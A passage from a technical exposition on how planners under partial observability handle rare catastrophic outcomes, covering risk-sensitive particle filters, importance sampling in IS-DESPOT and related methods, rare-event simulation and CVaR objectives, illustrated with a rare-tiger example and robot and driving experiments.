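Another approach is to add particles back. Orguner and Gustafsson (2008), in *Risk-Sensitive Particle Filters for Mitigating Sample Impoverishment*, describe jittering, or roughening, as a well-known way to restore variety. Jittering adds small random changes to the particles, which can recover a slightly different position but can't move a tiger from one door to the other. To recover that kind of state, the designer has to inject particles that contain it.

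Injected particles distort the belief if they have the same weight as the others. Suppose that after every sound, the filter replaces ten of its 1,000 particles with ones that place the tiger on the right. The estimated chance of a tiger on the right never falls below 1%, so listening always looks better than opening the right door. If the tiger is on the left, the agent may never open a door.

The distortion disappears if the ten particles have a total weight of 0.000314 after two left sounds. To find that weight, the agent has to calculate how probable its whole history would be if the tiger were on the right. It can replay the history from a new starting state to do this, but longer histories take more computation.

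### Exact beliefs, in whole or in part

An exact belief update keeps every state that is still possible given the model and the observations. It needs only one number in the rare-tiger problem, but a problem with twenty separate yes-or-no unknowns has over a million combinations. An exact update can also fail if the sensor model is wrong. Wendland and colleagues point out that an observation missing from a small dataset would get an estimated probability of zero, which could make the belief update divide by zero. They prevent this by adding a small constant to every count.

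A program can also lose dangerous states by deliberately deleting them. *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models and Semantic Safety Awareness* (Lemberg and Indelman, 2025) considers robots that must work out both where objects are and what they are. Ten objects with five possible classes each can be labeled in 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, ways. Several existing systems keep only a few of these hypotheses. If the true one is removed, the robot can no longer assess its risk, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest makes its belief overconfident.

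Lemberg and Indelman avoid the deletion by using the fact that the classes are independent once the positions are known. In the example, the program can then handle each object's five classes separately, which takes 50 terms for each sampled arrangement of positions. In their simulations, this was about as accurate as going through every combination. The method can efficiently calculate the probability of staying safe only for a fixed sequence of actions, so it could not evaluate a plan to listen and then choose a door according to the sound.

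This mixture of sampling and exact calculation is called Rao-Blackwellisation. The program samples the part of the state that is hard to calculate, and each particle carries an exact probability distribution over the rest. By the Rao-Blackwell theorem, replacing a random quantity with its expected value given the samples cannot increase an estimator's variance.

Suppose a robot with an uncertain position faces the two doors. Each particle would hold one possible position and the probability that the tiger is on the right. After two sounds from the left, that probability is 0.000314 in every particle, and two sounds from the right then return it to 0.01. Resampling can discard possible positions, but every particle that remains still includes the possibility that the tiger is on the right.

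The same method can keep the planner from omitting a state when it evaluates an action. The planner calculates the expected return of opening the right door from each particle's probability, instead of sampling whether the tiger is behind it. After the agent hears one sound from the left, this calculation always gives −7.8.

*Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* tests the approach on a simulated robot that searches rooms for victims while it maps the building. Each particle represents a possible position and direction for the robot, and carries distributions over the locations of landmarks and the presence of victims. This filter estimated positions more accurately with 10 particles than an ordinary particle filter did with 10,000.

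Planning improved too. POMCPOW, a version of POMCP for continuous observations, needed 1,500 simulations per decision to match the new planner's performance with 100 at a coarse setting. A third planner used the same partly exact belief but sampled from it during the search. With 500 simulations, it did only marginally better than the new planner at the coarse setting. The search therefore needed exact or near-exact averaging as well as a better belief.

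Each particle takes longer to update, and the sensor model must allow a direct formula. For victim detection, the researchers chose a less common curve because the logistic curve has no such formula. Maps made of small cells remain a problem, because one sensor beam depends on all the cells it crosses. If a beam crosses 30 cells that may each be empty or occupied, there are about a billion combinations.

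The search also averages predicted observations before it updates the exact distributions, which could be a weakness when warnings are rare. If an alarm counts as 1 and silence as 0, the average of one alarm and 999 silences is 0.001, a reading that an on-off alarm never gives. The rescue task did not test this, since its rewards are for finding victims and moving efficiently.

### Keeping particles in proportion to probability and cost

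Thrun and colleagues keep sampling the whole state but change which particles survive. They give the example of a Space Shuttle, whose engines are so unlikely to fail that an ordinary filter may not track the possibility. Their filter draws particles in proportion to

r(s) · b(s)

where b(s) is the probability of state s and r(s) measures how costly it would be to lose track of it. The initial particles follow this product, and the weight in the second step of the filter becomes

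w = O(s′, a, z) · r(s′) / r(s)

where s is the particle's old state and s′ its new one. Dividing by r(s) removes the emphasis from the previous step, so the filter does not count the same cost again at every update.

To find r, Thrun and colleagues solve a simplified planning problem in which the agent is either tracking the state well or has lost track of it. The agent chooses the best action when it is tracking well, and a mixture of random actions and the worst possible action when it has lost track. The value of r(s) is the difference in expected cost between the two cases.

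A rough version for the rare-tiger problem sets r to the loss from opening the wrong door, which is 10,010 if the tiger is on the right and 110 if it is on the left. Many more of the 1,000 particles are then expected to have the tiger on the right.

| Evidence so far | Ordinary filter | Risk-sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 479 |
| One left sound | 1.8 | 140 |
| Two left sounds | 0.31 | 28 |

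The filter is now almost certain to retain the state, but the share of particles in that state no longer equals the state's probability. If the planner used 28 particles in 1,000 as a 2.8% probability, it would calculate the value of opening the right door as −269 instead of +6.9. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each particle by 1/r(s), which restores the correct probability of 0.000314.

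Thrun and colleagues tested the filter with data from Pearl, a robot assistant in a home for elderly people. The robot was not allowed to cross some boundaries in the crowded dining room because it could hurt someone, and its sensors could detect obstacles only at a height of 34 cm. The researchers changed the robot's assumed location without giving the filter any data about the move, then measured how long the filter took to recover.

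| Measure | Ordinary filter | Risk-sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to recover at location A | 120 ± 13.7 | 89.3 ± 12.3 |
| Steps to recover at location B | 301 ± 35.2 | 203 ± 37.6 |
| Steps to recover at location C | 63.2 ± 6.2 | 53.2 ± 7.7 |
| Safety violations | 96.1 ± 14.1 | 57.4 ± 10.3 |

All three locations were in high-risk areas. The researchers call their filter almost twice as safe, which somewhat overstates a 40% fall in violations. They counted violations for a simple planner that always relied on the most likely position, so the experiment does not show how the filter would work with a planner that averages over its whole belief.

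The second test involved a rover with one wheel that jammed temporarily and another whose gear later broke. The two faults produced very similar sensor readings. With 1,000 or more particles, the risk-sensitive filter identified the rover's condition with almost no error, while the ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000. These results came from simulated data, and the researchers tuned the costs by hand.

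That tuning matters because extra particles for one state leave fewer for the others. If the designers underestimate how much harm a dangerous state can do, the filter may lose that state sooner than an ordinary filter would.

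## Drawing dangerous futures more often and correcting for it

The filter that Thrun and colleagues built keeps extra particles for high-risk states, then reweights the particles to correct for the excess. A planner can do the same with whole futures by drawing scenarios from a distribution in which the disaster is common and weighting each one to correct for the difference from its true probability. This technique, called importance sampling, can make it very unlikely that the planner's sample omits the disaster, but the planner needs some idea beforehand of which scenarios are dangerous.

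### How the weights keep the average right

Suppose p(x) is the true probability of scenario x and f(x) is a plan's return in it. The planner draws its K scenarios from another distribution q, the proposal, and computes

V̂ = (1/K) · Σᵢ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the scenario's weight. A scenario that the planner draws ten times too often counts for one tenth. The estimate is unbiased because q cancels in its average over repeated sampling:

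Σₓ q(x) · f(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σₓ p(x) · f(x)

This correction works only if the proposal q(x) is positive wherever p(x) · f(x) is not zero, because weighting the samples can't account for a disaster that the proposal never draws.

The choice of proposal determines the variance, which is

Var(V̂) = (1/K) · Σₓ (f(x) · p(x) − μ · q(x))² / q(x)

where μ is the plan's true value. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives practical advice from this formula. The numerator is small when q is roughly proportional to f · p, so the planner should favour scenarios that are probable or have large returns. The denominator makes the variance very large if q is close to zero somewhere that matters. The best proposal is proportional to |f(x)| · p(x). When returns are never negative, this proposal has zero variance because every weighted return equals μ, but computing the weights would require knowing μ already.

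Take the plan of opening the right door in the rare-tiger problem before hearing anything. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, the planner drew a tiger on the right with probability 0.60 instead of 0.01. Those scenarios have a weight of 0.01/0.60 = 1/60, and the others have a weight of 0.99/0.40 = 2.475. The weighted returns are therefore −166.7 and 24.75, and their mean is

0.60 × (−166.7) + 0.40 × 24.75 = −90.1

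The mean is unchanged, but the standard deviation per scenario falls from 996 to 94. The number of scenarios needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the planner needs about 113 times fewer. The table compares several proposals, and its last column shows the effect of using the same scenarios to value a sure reward of 5.

| Chance of drawing a tiger on the right | Standard deviation, opening the right door | Scenarios for a typical error of 10 points | Standard deviation, sure reward of 5 |
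|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (true probability) | 996 | about 9,900 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 303 | about 920 | 1.5 |
| 0.60 | 94 | about 88 | 6.0 |
| 0.91 (best for opening the door) | 63 | about 40 | 15.7 |
| 0.999 | 316 | about 1,000 | 157 |

A proposal can draw dangerous futures too often. At 0.999, the planner hardly ever draws a safe door, and each one it does draw has a weight of 990. The last column shows that a proposal suited to one plan can also add a lot of noise to the estimated value of another, even one whose return is certain.

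The best proposal in the table still leaves a standard deviation of 63 because the returns have both signs. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, describes avoiding this by subtracting a known constant and sampling the positive and negative remainders separately. If the planner subtracts 10 from every return, a safe door contributes nothing and the tiger has a return of −10,010 with probability 0.01. One scenario with the tiger then gives the exact expected return, 10 − 100.1 = −90.1. Nothing is left to estimate in this example because the agent knows the tiger's probability and the plan has only two outcomes. The same idea can still help in larger problems if most futures have nearly the same return.

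### Normalised weights

Another estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by K:

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

The self-normalized estimator is useful when the planner knows p only up to a constant factor, since the factor cancels. If every future gives a reward of 5, the estimate is also exactly 5, whatever the weights.

Normalising the weights introduces a bias. With one scenario, the weight cancels and the estimate is that scenario's return, so under the 0.60 proposal the average estimate for opening the right door would be −5,996. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of scenarios, and is about half a point when K is 500. With that many scenarios, normalising roughly doubles the estimate's typical error for this plan, from 4.2 points to 9.

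A better proposal would improve this only slightly. Owen explains that the best proposal for normalised weights is proportional to p(x) · |f(x) − μ|, and that even with it the variance of the estimate cannot approach zero. For a single rare event, this proposal draws the event half the time. In the tiger example, it gives a standard deviation per scenario of 198, compared with 202 for the learned proposal.

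Normalised weights give a better estimate when most of a plan's return is the same in every future. If a plan returns about 300 in every future and the weights happen to sum to 10% more than they should, the unnormalised estimate is about 30 points too high, while the normalised one is correct. Planners compare many plans, some with almost constant returns and some dangerous, so neither estimator is always better.

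Zhou (2025), in *From Minimax Optimal Importance Sampling to Uniformly Ergodic Importance-tempered MCMC*, shows that the safest proposal for normalised weights, if the returns could be anything, is the true distribution, unless one state has a probability above one half. In that case the proposal should draw that state less often. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.99, so this rule would also favour drawing the right-hand tiger more often, whatever the penalty. If the safe futures are spread over thousands of states, none with a probability above one half, the true distribution remains the safest proposal under this rule.

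### IS-DESPOT

Luo and colleagues added importance sampling to DESPOT in 2016 and published an extended version in 2019. Their planner, IS-DESPOT, draws K scenarios from a proposal distribution, builds the same kind of tree as DESPOT, and chooses the plan with the highest weighted average return minus the usual penalty on plan size. The proposal can change the probabilities of starting states, state transitions and observations. The planner multiplies the reward at each step by the weight accumulated by then, so later random events add no noise to the weighted reward.

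The best proposal for ordinary importance sampling depends on f(x), which the planner can calculate exactly once it has drawn x. A POMDP planner that draws a starting state still has to simulate what follows, and the return can vary widely from that same state. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, the best proposal for the starting state is proportional to

b(s) · √( E[v | s]² + Var(v | s) )

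where b(s) is the belief and v is the return from state s. A state therefore deserves extra scenarios if its average return is large in either direction or if its return is very variable.

The rare-tiger problem shows why the variance matters. In simulations with ordinary DESPOT, the return averaged 4.36 with a variance of 7.34 when the tiger was on the left, and −65.84 with a variance of about 567,000 when it was on the right. The agent usually listened and avoided the tiger, which kept the second average from being much lower. The square root of the squared average plus the variance is 5.1 for the left and 756 for the right. Multiplying these by the beliefs of 0.99 and 0.01 gives 5.1 and 7.6, so the planner draws the tiger on the right 60% of the time. With the averages alone, it would do so about 13% of the time.

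The planner combines these factors with the current belief, so the emphasis adjusts as the agent learns. After one sound from the left, the planner draws the tiger on the right with probability 0.21. A set of 32 scenarios then has a 0.06% chance of including no tiger on the right, compared with 94% under plain sampling. Plain sampling therefore estimates the value of opening the right-hand door as +10 in 94% of sets, although the true value is −7.8. The weighted estimate is above zero in about 18% of sets and above 5 in fewer than 3%, so IS-DESPOT can work well with far fewer scenarios.

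The proposal also cannot draw a dangerous state that the particle filter has already lost, because the formula multiplies by b(s), which is zero for that state.

### What the planner gained in simulation

Luo and colleagues compared two versions of IS-DESPOT with DESPOT and POMCP on five tasks. Every planner had one second to plan each step. DESPOT and both versions of IS-DESPOT used 500 scenarios, or 100 in Pocman. To learn each proposal, the researchers ran 50,000 simulations in advance and recorded the returns that followed each state. In large problems, they grouped states by a few features, such as the distance to the nearest landmine, and calculated the mean and variance of the returns for each group.

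| Average return | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, unnormalised | IS-DESPOT, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tiger | −5.60 | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Landmines | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| RockSample | 15.32 | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman | 294.16 | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

Both versions of IS-DESPOT had higher averages on the first three tasks, which have rare disasters. In RockSample, a robot collects valuable rocks on a grid and can lose only a few points on a bad one. With no rare disaster to draw more often, importance sampling made no clear difference. It also gives no advantage in the original, symmetric tiger problem, because the best proposal for that problem is flat.

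In the aircraft task, where a collision carries a penalty of 1,000, the learned proposal ignores some obstacle positions from which a collision is impossible in the remaining steps. The normalised version clearly outperformed DESPOT, but the 95% confidence intervals of DESPOT and the unnormalised version overlap.

With normalised weights, the proposal must sometimes draw those safe positions. It needs a positive chance of drawing every possible state, including states with a return of zero, because they all count in the denominator. If it leaves out positions that hold half of the true probability, the estimated chance of a collision doubles, and drawing more scenarios does not correct it. This error makes the aircraft too cautious, which may do little harm in a task where a small detour subtracts only one point.

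In Pocman, Luo and colleagues first increased the chance that simulated ghosts would chase the agent by the same amount at every distance. This hand-made proposal was sensible but too crude, and the normalised planner averaged 317.02 with it, about the same as DESPOT. The learned proposal varied the increase with distance, and the average rose to 326.92. Without normalised weights, even the learned proposal gave no improvement, which the team attributes to the high variance of the weights in this complex task.

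### A vehicle among pedestrians

The 2019 version adds tests on a small autonomous vehicle that drives among pedestrians at up to 1.2 metres per second. Luo and colleagues could not collect enough driving data to learn a proposal, so they examined near-collisions from earlier drives with DESPOT. They found that the planner had not sampled people who suddenly changed direction, people who walked straight into the vehicle, or brakes that failed several times in a row. They then manually raised the probability of sampling these events.

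In one staged scene, a pedestrian walked towards a shop and then turned towards a garage. DESPOT had drawn almost no scenarios in which he turned, so the vehicle accelerated and later had to make an emergency stop. With IS-DESPOT, the vehicle held its speed, braked when he turned, and let him pass. This shows how the method can work, but one scene is not enough to measure how much safer it makes the vehicle.

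The researchers ran 15,000 simulated trials with each planner. The collision rate was almost four times lower with IS-DESPOT than with DESPOT, while travel time and total acceleration were similar. Raising the collision penalty did little to reduce collisions. A higher penalty should make a planner more cautious if its samples include collisions, so this result supports the researchers' view that DESPOT's samples were missing them. But the size of the improvement is uncertain because the collision rates were below one in a thousand, which means each planner had around a dozen collisions at most.

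### Learning about a disaster that the simulations never meet

The vehicle's designers knew what to look for because earlier drives had produced near-collisions. The learning method also depends on encountering the danger, because its simulations draw events with their ordinary probabilities. If the disaster has a one-in-a-million probability per run, 50,000 runs have only about a 5% chance of including it, compared with over 99% if the probability is one in 10,000.

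When the runs miss the disaster, the dangerous states appear to have ordinary returns, and the proposal does not draw them more often. The planner may even do worse than before, because if all the recorded returns in a group of states happen to be zero, the formula gives that group zero probability and the planner can never draw a disaster there. Keeping a minimum probability for every group prevents this, but does not direct extra samples toward the disaster.

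Learning in advance still has an advantage. The 50,000 runs are a hundred times as many as the 500 scenarios available for one decision, and the planner can use what it learns from them at every later step. This makes dangers with probabilities around one in 10,000 much easier to handle. As probabilities fall below that, the runs become increasingly likely to omit the danger, which is the same problem the planner has with its own scenarios.

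Luo and colleagues suggest repeating the process by running IS-DESPOT with the first proposal, learning a second proposal from those runs, and so on. They leave the question of convergence for later work. Repeating the process could improve the emphasis on known dangers, but a better planner also has fewer accidents to learn from. If it avoided a hazard completely, later runs would contain no losses from that hazard, and the next proposal could stop emphasising it. Keeping the losses from earlier rounds in the data would reduce this risk.

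### A proposal that fits one plan and misleads about another

A further difficulty is that the best proposal depends on the policy. Luo and colleagues learn it from ordinary DESPOT runs and then use it to compare all the plans in the tree. They prove that this is reasonable if, in every state, the squared mean and the variance of the return are at most 1 + ε times as large under the new policy as under the old one. The variance of the new policy's estimate is then at most

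(1 + ε) · ( V₀ + V*²/K )

where V₀ is the variance for the old policy and V* is the value of an optimal policy.

When outcomes can be catastrophic, ε can be very large. When the tiger was on the right, DESPOT's average return was −65.84, but a plan that opens the right door at once has a return of −10,000. The squared means differ by a factor of about 23,000, so the theorem gives almost no guarantee. The proposal still works for both plans because the same hidden state is dangerous for both.

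A proposal fitted to one plan's hazard can undersample another's. Suppose a robot can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel. The bridge collapses and the tunnel floods with probability 0.001 each, and the two never happen together. Either route returns 10 normally and −10,000 in its own disaster, so each is worth about zero. A proposal fitted to crossing the bridge draws the collapse half the time but the flood only once in 2,000 scenarios, half as often as plain sampling. With 500 scenarios, the chance of missing the flood rises from 61% to 78%. If the planner misses it, it values the tunnel at about 10 and may prefer it to a safe option worth 5.

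*LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) addresses the dependence on the policy by training the proposal together with the planner. A neural network takes the current belief and observation and sets how often to sample each route that nearby road users might take. Training favours proposals that lower the planner's estimated value, while the planner searches for the plan with the highest value. The method weights only the starting state, which contains the road users' intentions, so the weights do not grow with each step.

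The weights leave the average estimate of each fixed plan unchanged, but the planner picks the highest estimate, which is too high on average. A proposal that covers the dangerous futures reduces this excess, so in principle the network can earn its reward for lowering the value by making the estimates more accurate.

Danesh and colleagues tested the planner in simulated traffic on maps of places in Ethiopia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. In 400 test runs with new starting conditions, it had 0.007 collisions per 1,000 steps, compared with 0.014 for a version of DESPOT that sampled all routes equally often. The planner also travelled further on average. Both comparison versions of DESPOT used hand-made proposals, so the test does not measure the improvement over plain sampling.

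Training began with all routes sampled equally, much as Yoon and colleagues had sampled all outcomes equally in Zenotravel, so unlikely routes appeared in the training data from the start. This avoids much of the circularity in learning from ordinary runs, but only for behaviour that the designers included in the list of possible routes. The method also gives no extra emphasis to hazards that begin later, such as repeated brake failures.

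### Weights that grow with every step

When the proposal changes the probabilities at many steps, the planner has to multiply the weights of those steps. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of slipping at each of 20 steps, and the planner draws slips with probability 0.34. Each step without a slip has a weight of 0.99/0.66 = 1.5, so a future with no slips has a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325.

That future has a true probability of 82%, but under the proposal it appears only once in about 4,000 scenarios. A sample of 500 therefore has an 88% chance of missing it, so the planner is now likely to overlook the ordinary future instead of the disasters. A plan that returns 10 in every future would get an average estimate of only about 1.8 from the samples that miss the ordinary one. Normalised weights would value this plan correctly, but they would greatly overstate the chance of slipping.

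A gentler proposal works much better. If the planner draws slips with probability 0.05, a scenario without slips has a weight of only 2.3, and 64% of scenarios still contain at least one. Owen cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples required is roughly the exponential of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight when scenarios follow the true distribution. For the robot, this comes to about 1,500 scenarios with the strong proposal and fewer than 2 with the gentle one. These figures are only orders of magnitude, and a small number does not guarantee that the sample contains enough disasters.

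In another example, Owen estimates the chance that a software project with ten tasks takes more than 70 days. Making every task four times as long on average works poorly, since one of the 10,000 samples carries 43% of the total weight and the effective sample size is only 4.9. It works much better to use knowledge of the project and lengthen only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 samples, this gives an estimate of 0.000032 with a standard error of about 1% of that value, and the variance is about 1,200 times smaller than with plain sampling.

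As with plain sampling, an estimate can be poor even when its estimated variance is small, because a sample that misses the ordinary future contains only small weights. The average of the unnormalised weights is a more useful check, since it should be close to 1. In the slip example, it would usually be far below 1.

A defensive mixture limits how large the weights can get. The planner draws some of its scenarios from the true distribution and the rest from the proposal, and calculates every weight from the combined distribution. If one tenth come from the true distribution, no weight can exceed 10, because the mixture draws every scenario at least one tenth as often as the true distribution would. The planner must choose between the distributions once per scenario, because choosing again at each of 20 steps would raise the guaranteed limit from 10 to 10²⁰.

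Large weights also loosen the error bound that Luo and colleagues prove for IS-DESPOT, because the largest possible weight multiplies the bound's error term. At least one weight is always 1 or more, so this bound is never tighter than the one for plain sampling. For the learned tiger proposal, the largest starting weight of 2.475 would raise the earlier term of 22,400 points to about 55,000, even though the planner's results improved. The theorem shows that importance sampling can still converge, but the evidence that it helps has to come from the variance formula and the experiments.

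### Searching for failures before planning

When ordinary simulations are unlikely to produce a disaster, a program can use the cross-entropy method to search for one in stages. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the method as fitting the proposal to a sequence of increasingly rare failure regions.

1. Simulate 1,000 drives and record how close each came to a collision.
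2. Select the closest 10%, whether or not they ended in a collision.
3. Adjust the proposal so that it produces drives like these more often, using weights to account for how the program drew them.
4. Repeat until at least 10% of the drives end in a collision.
5. Draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and calculate the weighted estimate.

The method can concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another. Owen tests it on two independent standard normal variables, where failure means that at least one exceeds 6. The two ways of failing are equally likely, but the proposal moves towards only one of them, so the final estimate is about half the true probability. For a planner, this could be worse than a factor-of-two error, because the failure it misses may be the only one that threatens a particular plan.

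Multilevel splitting keeps the original probabilities and instead copies the simulations that reach a moderately dangerous level, then continues from there to the next level. The estimated probability of disaster is the product of the fractions of simulations that reach each level from the one before. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which uses the technique for a different purpose, traces it to Kahn and Harris in 1951 and the adaptive version to later work by Cérou, Guyader and colleagues.

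For example, if a disaster requires passing six levels, and one in ten simulations that reach a level passes it, the disaster's probability is one in a million. With 1,000 simulations per level, the program uses 6,000 and would have a typical error of about 23% under ideal conditions. Plain sampling would need about 18 million simulations for the same accuracy. In practice, the copies are not independent because they share a history, so the error can be larger.

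The levels have to measure progress towards the disaster. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the method's efficiency depends strongly on where the levels are. Distance is a natural measure for an aircraft approaching an obstacle. The tiger problem has no such measure, since the tiger is either behind the right door or not, and no simulation can come partway to the disaster. The cross-entropy method has the same difficulty because it also relies on identifying which harmless runs came close.

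Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance systems, treats the search for failures as a planning problem. A search program controls the random disturbances in a simulation and is rewarded for causing a failure and penalised for using unlikely disturbances. The method looks for a likely path to failure but does not by itself estimate the total probability of failure. A designer could use its results to choose which events to emphasise in a proposal distribution. The failures it finds are specific to the system tested, so a plan that behaves differently may fail in other ways.

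A planner can combine several failures in one proposal by giving each a share of the scenarios and reserving another share for ordinary futures. Owen mentions a study of electrical grids with about 5,000 ways to fail. A planner with 500 scenarios could not cover them all, so it would need to quickly choose the failures relevant to its current decision. Danesh and colleagues note that earlier methods built proposals offline to test driving policies, and that time limits make it difficult to build them during planning.

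Some recent planners use importance weights for other purposes. *Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) moves particles through a series of intermediate distributions so that they fit a new observation better. This can reduce the loss of particles after an informative observation, but it does not favour states for being dangerous. *Think Fast and Far* (2026) uses normalised weights to prove that a long-horizon planner converges.

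Outside planning, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often an AI agent's own random choices lead to a rare event. They sample from another language model, which a program trains to produce the event more often. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling in the settings where they could best check the answer. Such an estimate could give a planner the outside accident rate that its own samples lack, but it applies to the agent they tested, and the rate changes if the planner changes that agent's behaviour.

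## Objectives that give the worst outcomes more weight

Importance sampling changes how a planner estimates the expected return, but the planner still tries to maximise that return. Another response to rare disasters is to maximise a different quantity, such as the average return over the worst 5% of futures. The planner still has to estimate this quantity from samples.

### The mean of the worst cases

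The most common cautious objective is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the mean outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose the agent in the rare-tiger problem opens the right door before hearing anything, and α is 5%. The worst 5% of cases are the 1% with the tiger and another 4% in which the door is safe, so the CVaR is

(0.01 × (−10,000) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −1,992

The general definition for a return G is

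CVaR_α(G) = max over w of { w − E[max(w − G, 0)] / α }

where the best w is the return that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

A 1999 result by Artzner and colleagues gives another interpretation of CVaR. It is the lowest expected return that changing the probabilities of futures can produce, if no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 5% the factor is 20, so the chance of the tiger can rise from 0.01 to 0.20. The expected return is then 0.20 × (−10,000) + 0.80 × 10 = −1,992, the same value as before.

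| Evidence so far | Mean return of opening the right door | Mean of the worst 5% | Mean of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −90.1 | −1,992 | −10,000 |
| One left sound | −7.8 | −346 | −1,771 |
| Two left sounds | +6.9 | −53 | −305 |
| Three left sounds | +9.4 | −1.1 | −46 |
| Four left sounds | +9.9 | +8.0 | +0.2 |

As long as the tiger's probability is below 5%, using CVaR at 5% has the same effect on this action as multiplying the loss from the tiger by 20.

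### Caution cannot find a missing disaster

If none of the sampled scenarios contains the tiger, every sampled return is 10, so the mean of the worst 5%, or of any other fraction, is also 10. CVaR at the 5% level gives the worst sampled returns twenty times their usual weight, but it gives no weight to outcomes missing from the sample.

When the agent has heard one sound from the left and samples 500 scenarios, giving the worst outcomes more weight doesn't change its decision. Under either objective, it opens the right door if no sampled scenario has the tiger behind it and leaves it closed otherwise, because a single scenario with the tiger there makes the value of opening the door negative under both.

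Giving the worst outcomes more weight also makes much rarer disasters relevant. An agent that maximises the mean can ignore a tiger with a probability well below 1 in 1,000, but for CVaR at 5% the threshold is about 1 in 20,000. To have a 99% chance of drawing a disaster that rare, the planner needs about 92,000 scenarios, compared with 4,600 for a 1 in 1,000 disaster. After two left sounds, the CVaR of opening the door is −53, but 85% of samples of 500 scenarios give an estimate of +10.

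A small α also leaves few scenarios to average. With 500 scenarios, the worst 1% is only five. The worst 0.1% is less than one, so the estimate is just the worst return in the sample. Importance sampling can put more scenarios in the tail, provided the proposal distribution covers the disaster.

Giving the worst outcomes more weight does help when the sample includes the disaster, but too rarely. With 2,590 scenarios drawn after one left sound, an agent using CVaR at 5% keeps the door closed if even one scenario has the tiger behind it. It therefore wrongly opens the door in only 1% of samples, compared with 16% when it uses the ordinary average.

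### Bounds on the tail

The planner can allow for what it may have missed by using the worst possible return, as with the intervals for the mean. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove bounds of this kind for the CVaR of the total return. Their starting point is two distributions whose cumulative probabilities differ by at most ε everywhere. If ε is smaller than α, the CVaR of the first is at least

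(ε/α) · (worst possible return) + (1 − ε/α) · (CVaR of the second at level α − ε)

If ε is α or more, the bound is just the worst possible return.

The second distribution can be the sample itself. For K scenarios and an error probability of δ, ε is then √(ln(1/δ)/(2K)). With α and δ both at 5%, the bound for opening the right door stays at −10,000 until K reaches about 600, whatever the sample contains. Raising the bound above zero takes about 600 million scenarios, all without a tiger, which is 400 times as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires for the mean.

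To tighten the bounds, Pariente and Indelman also prove a version that replaces the worst possible return with the worst sampled one, which brings back the omission problem. Suppose a plan's total return is −10,000 with probability 0.00178 and 10 otherwise, and the planner draws 500 scenarios from the correct model. According to the theorem, the bound holds with a probability of about 95%. This is false for this plan, because 41% of such sets of 500 scenarios contain no disaster, and the bound is then +10 while the true CVaR is −346.

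The bounds are mainly meant to speed up planning. A planner can simulate with a faster, less accurate sensor model, use ε to account for the difference between the two models, and discard plans whose bounds are clearly worse. Pariente and Indelman compared one safe and one dangerous sequence of actions in each of three simulated tasks. The less accurate model distinguished the safe sequence from the dangerous one in every task and ran 7.6 to 20.9 times faster. For a policy taken from a trained neural network, it was about five times faster. The dangerous routes in these tests led straight through a hazard, so the samples were almost certain to include it.

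### A plan that the agent later rejects

CVaR of the total return raises another difficulty when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. Suppose an agent enters a building where an alarm sounds with probability 0.1. Without an alarm, its return is 10. After an alarm, it can retreat for a return of −50 or press on for a return of 0 with probability 0.9 and −300 with probability 0.1.

| Plan after an alarm | CVaR at 10%, before entering | CVaR at 10%, after the alarm | Expected return after the alarm |
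|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Press on | −30 | −300 | −30 |

Before the agent enters, the worst 10% of futures are exactly those with an alarm. Pressing on has a better average outcome than retreating in those futures, so the agent plans to press on. Once the alarm sounds, the worst 10% of the remaining futures all end in −300 if the agent presses on, so retreating is now better under the same objective.

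An objective is time-consistent if a plan that is best now remains best, by the same objective, after each observation the agent may receive. The expected return is time-consistent, but CVaR of the total return is not. An agent that replans to maximize CVaR can therefore change its plan and end up worse off. For example, if the agent could stay outside for a return of −40, it would go in instead because it expects a CVaR of −30. But it would retreat after an alarm, so its CVaR would be −50, which is worse than staying outside.

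The agent could keep to its first plan by adjusting α as it learns. After the alarm, it would use α = 100%, since all the remaining futures belong to the original worst 10%. In 2015, Chow and colleagues used this idea to build a solution method for problems with visible states, but the planner has to keep track of much more than the current belief.

### Applying CVaR at every step

Iterated CVaR restores time consistency by applying the cautious average afresh at each step. The value of an action is

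Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ · CVaR_α[ V(b′) ]

where R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward under the current belief b, and b′ is the belief after the next observation. In the building, the planner works backwards. Pressing on is worth −300 after an alarm, so the agent will retreat, and the value of entering is −50 from the start.

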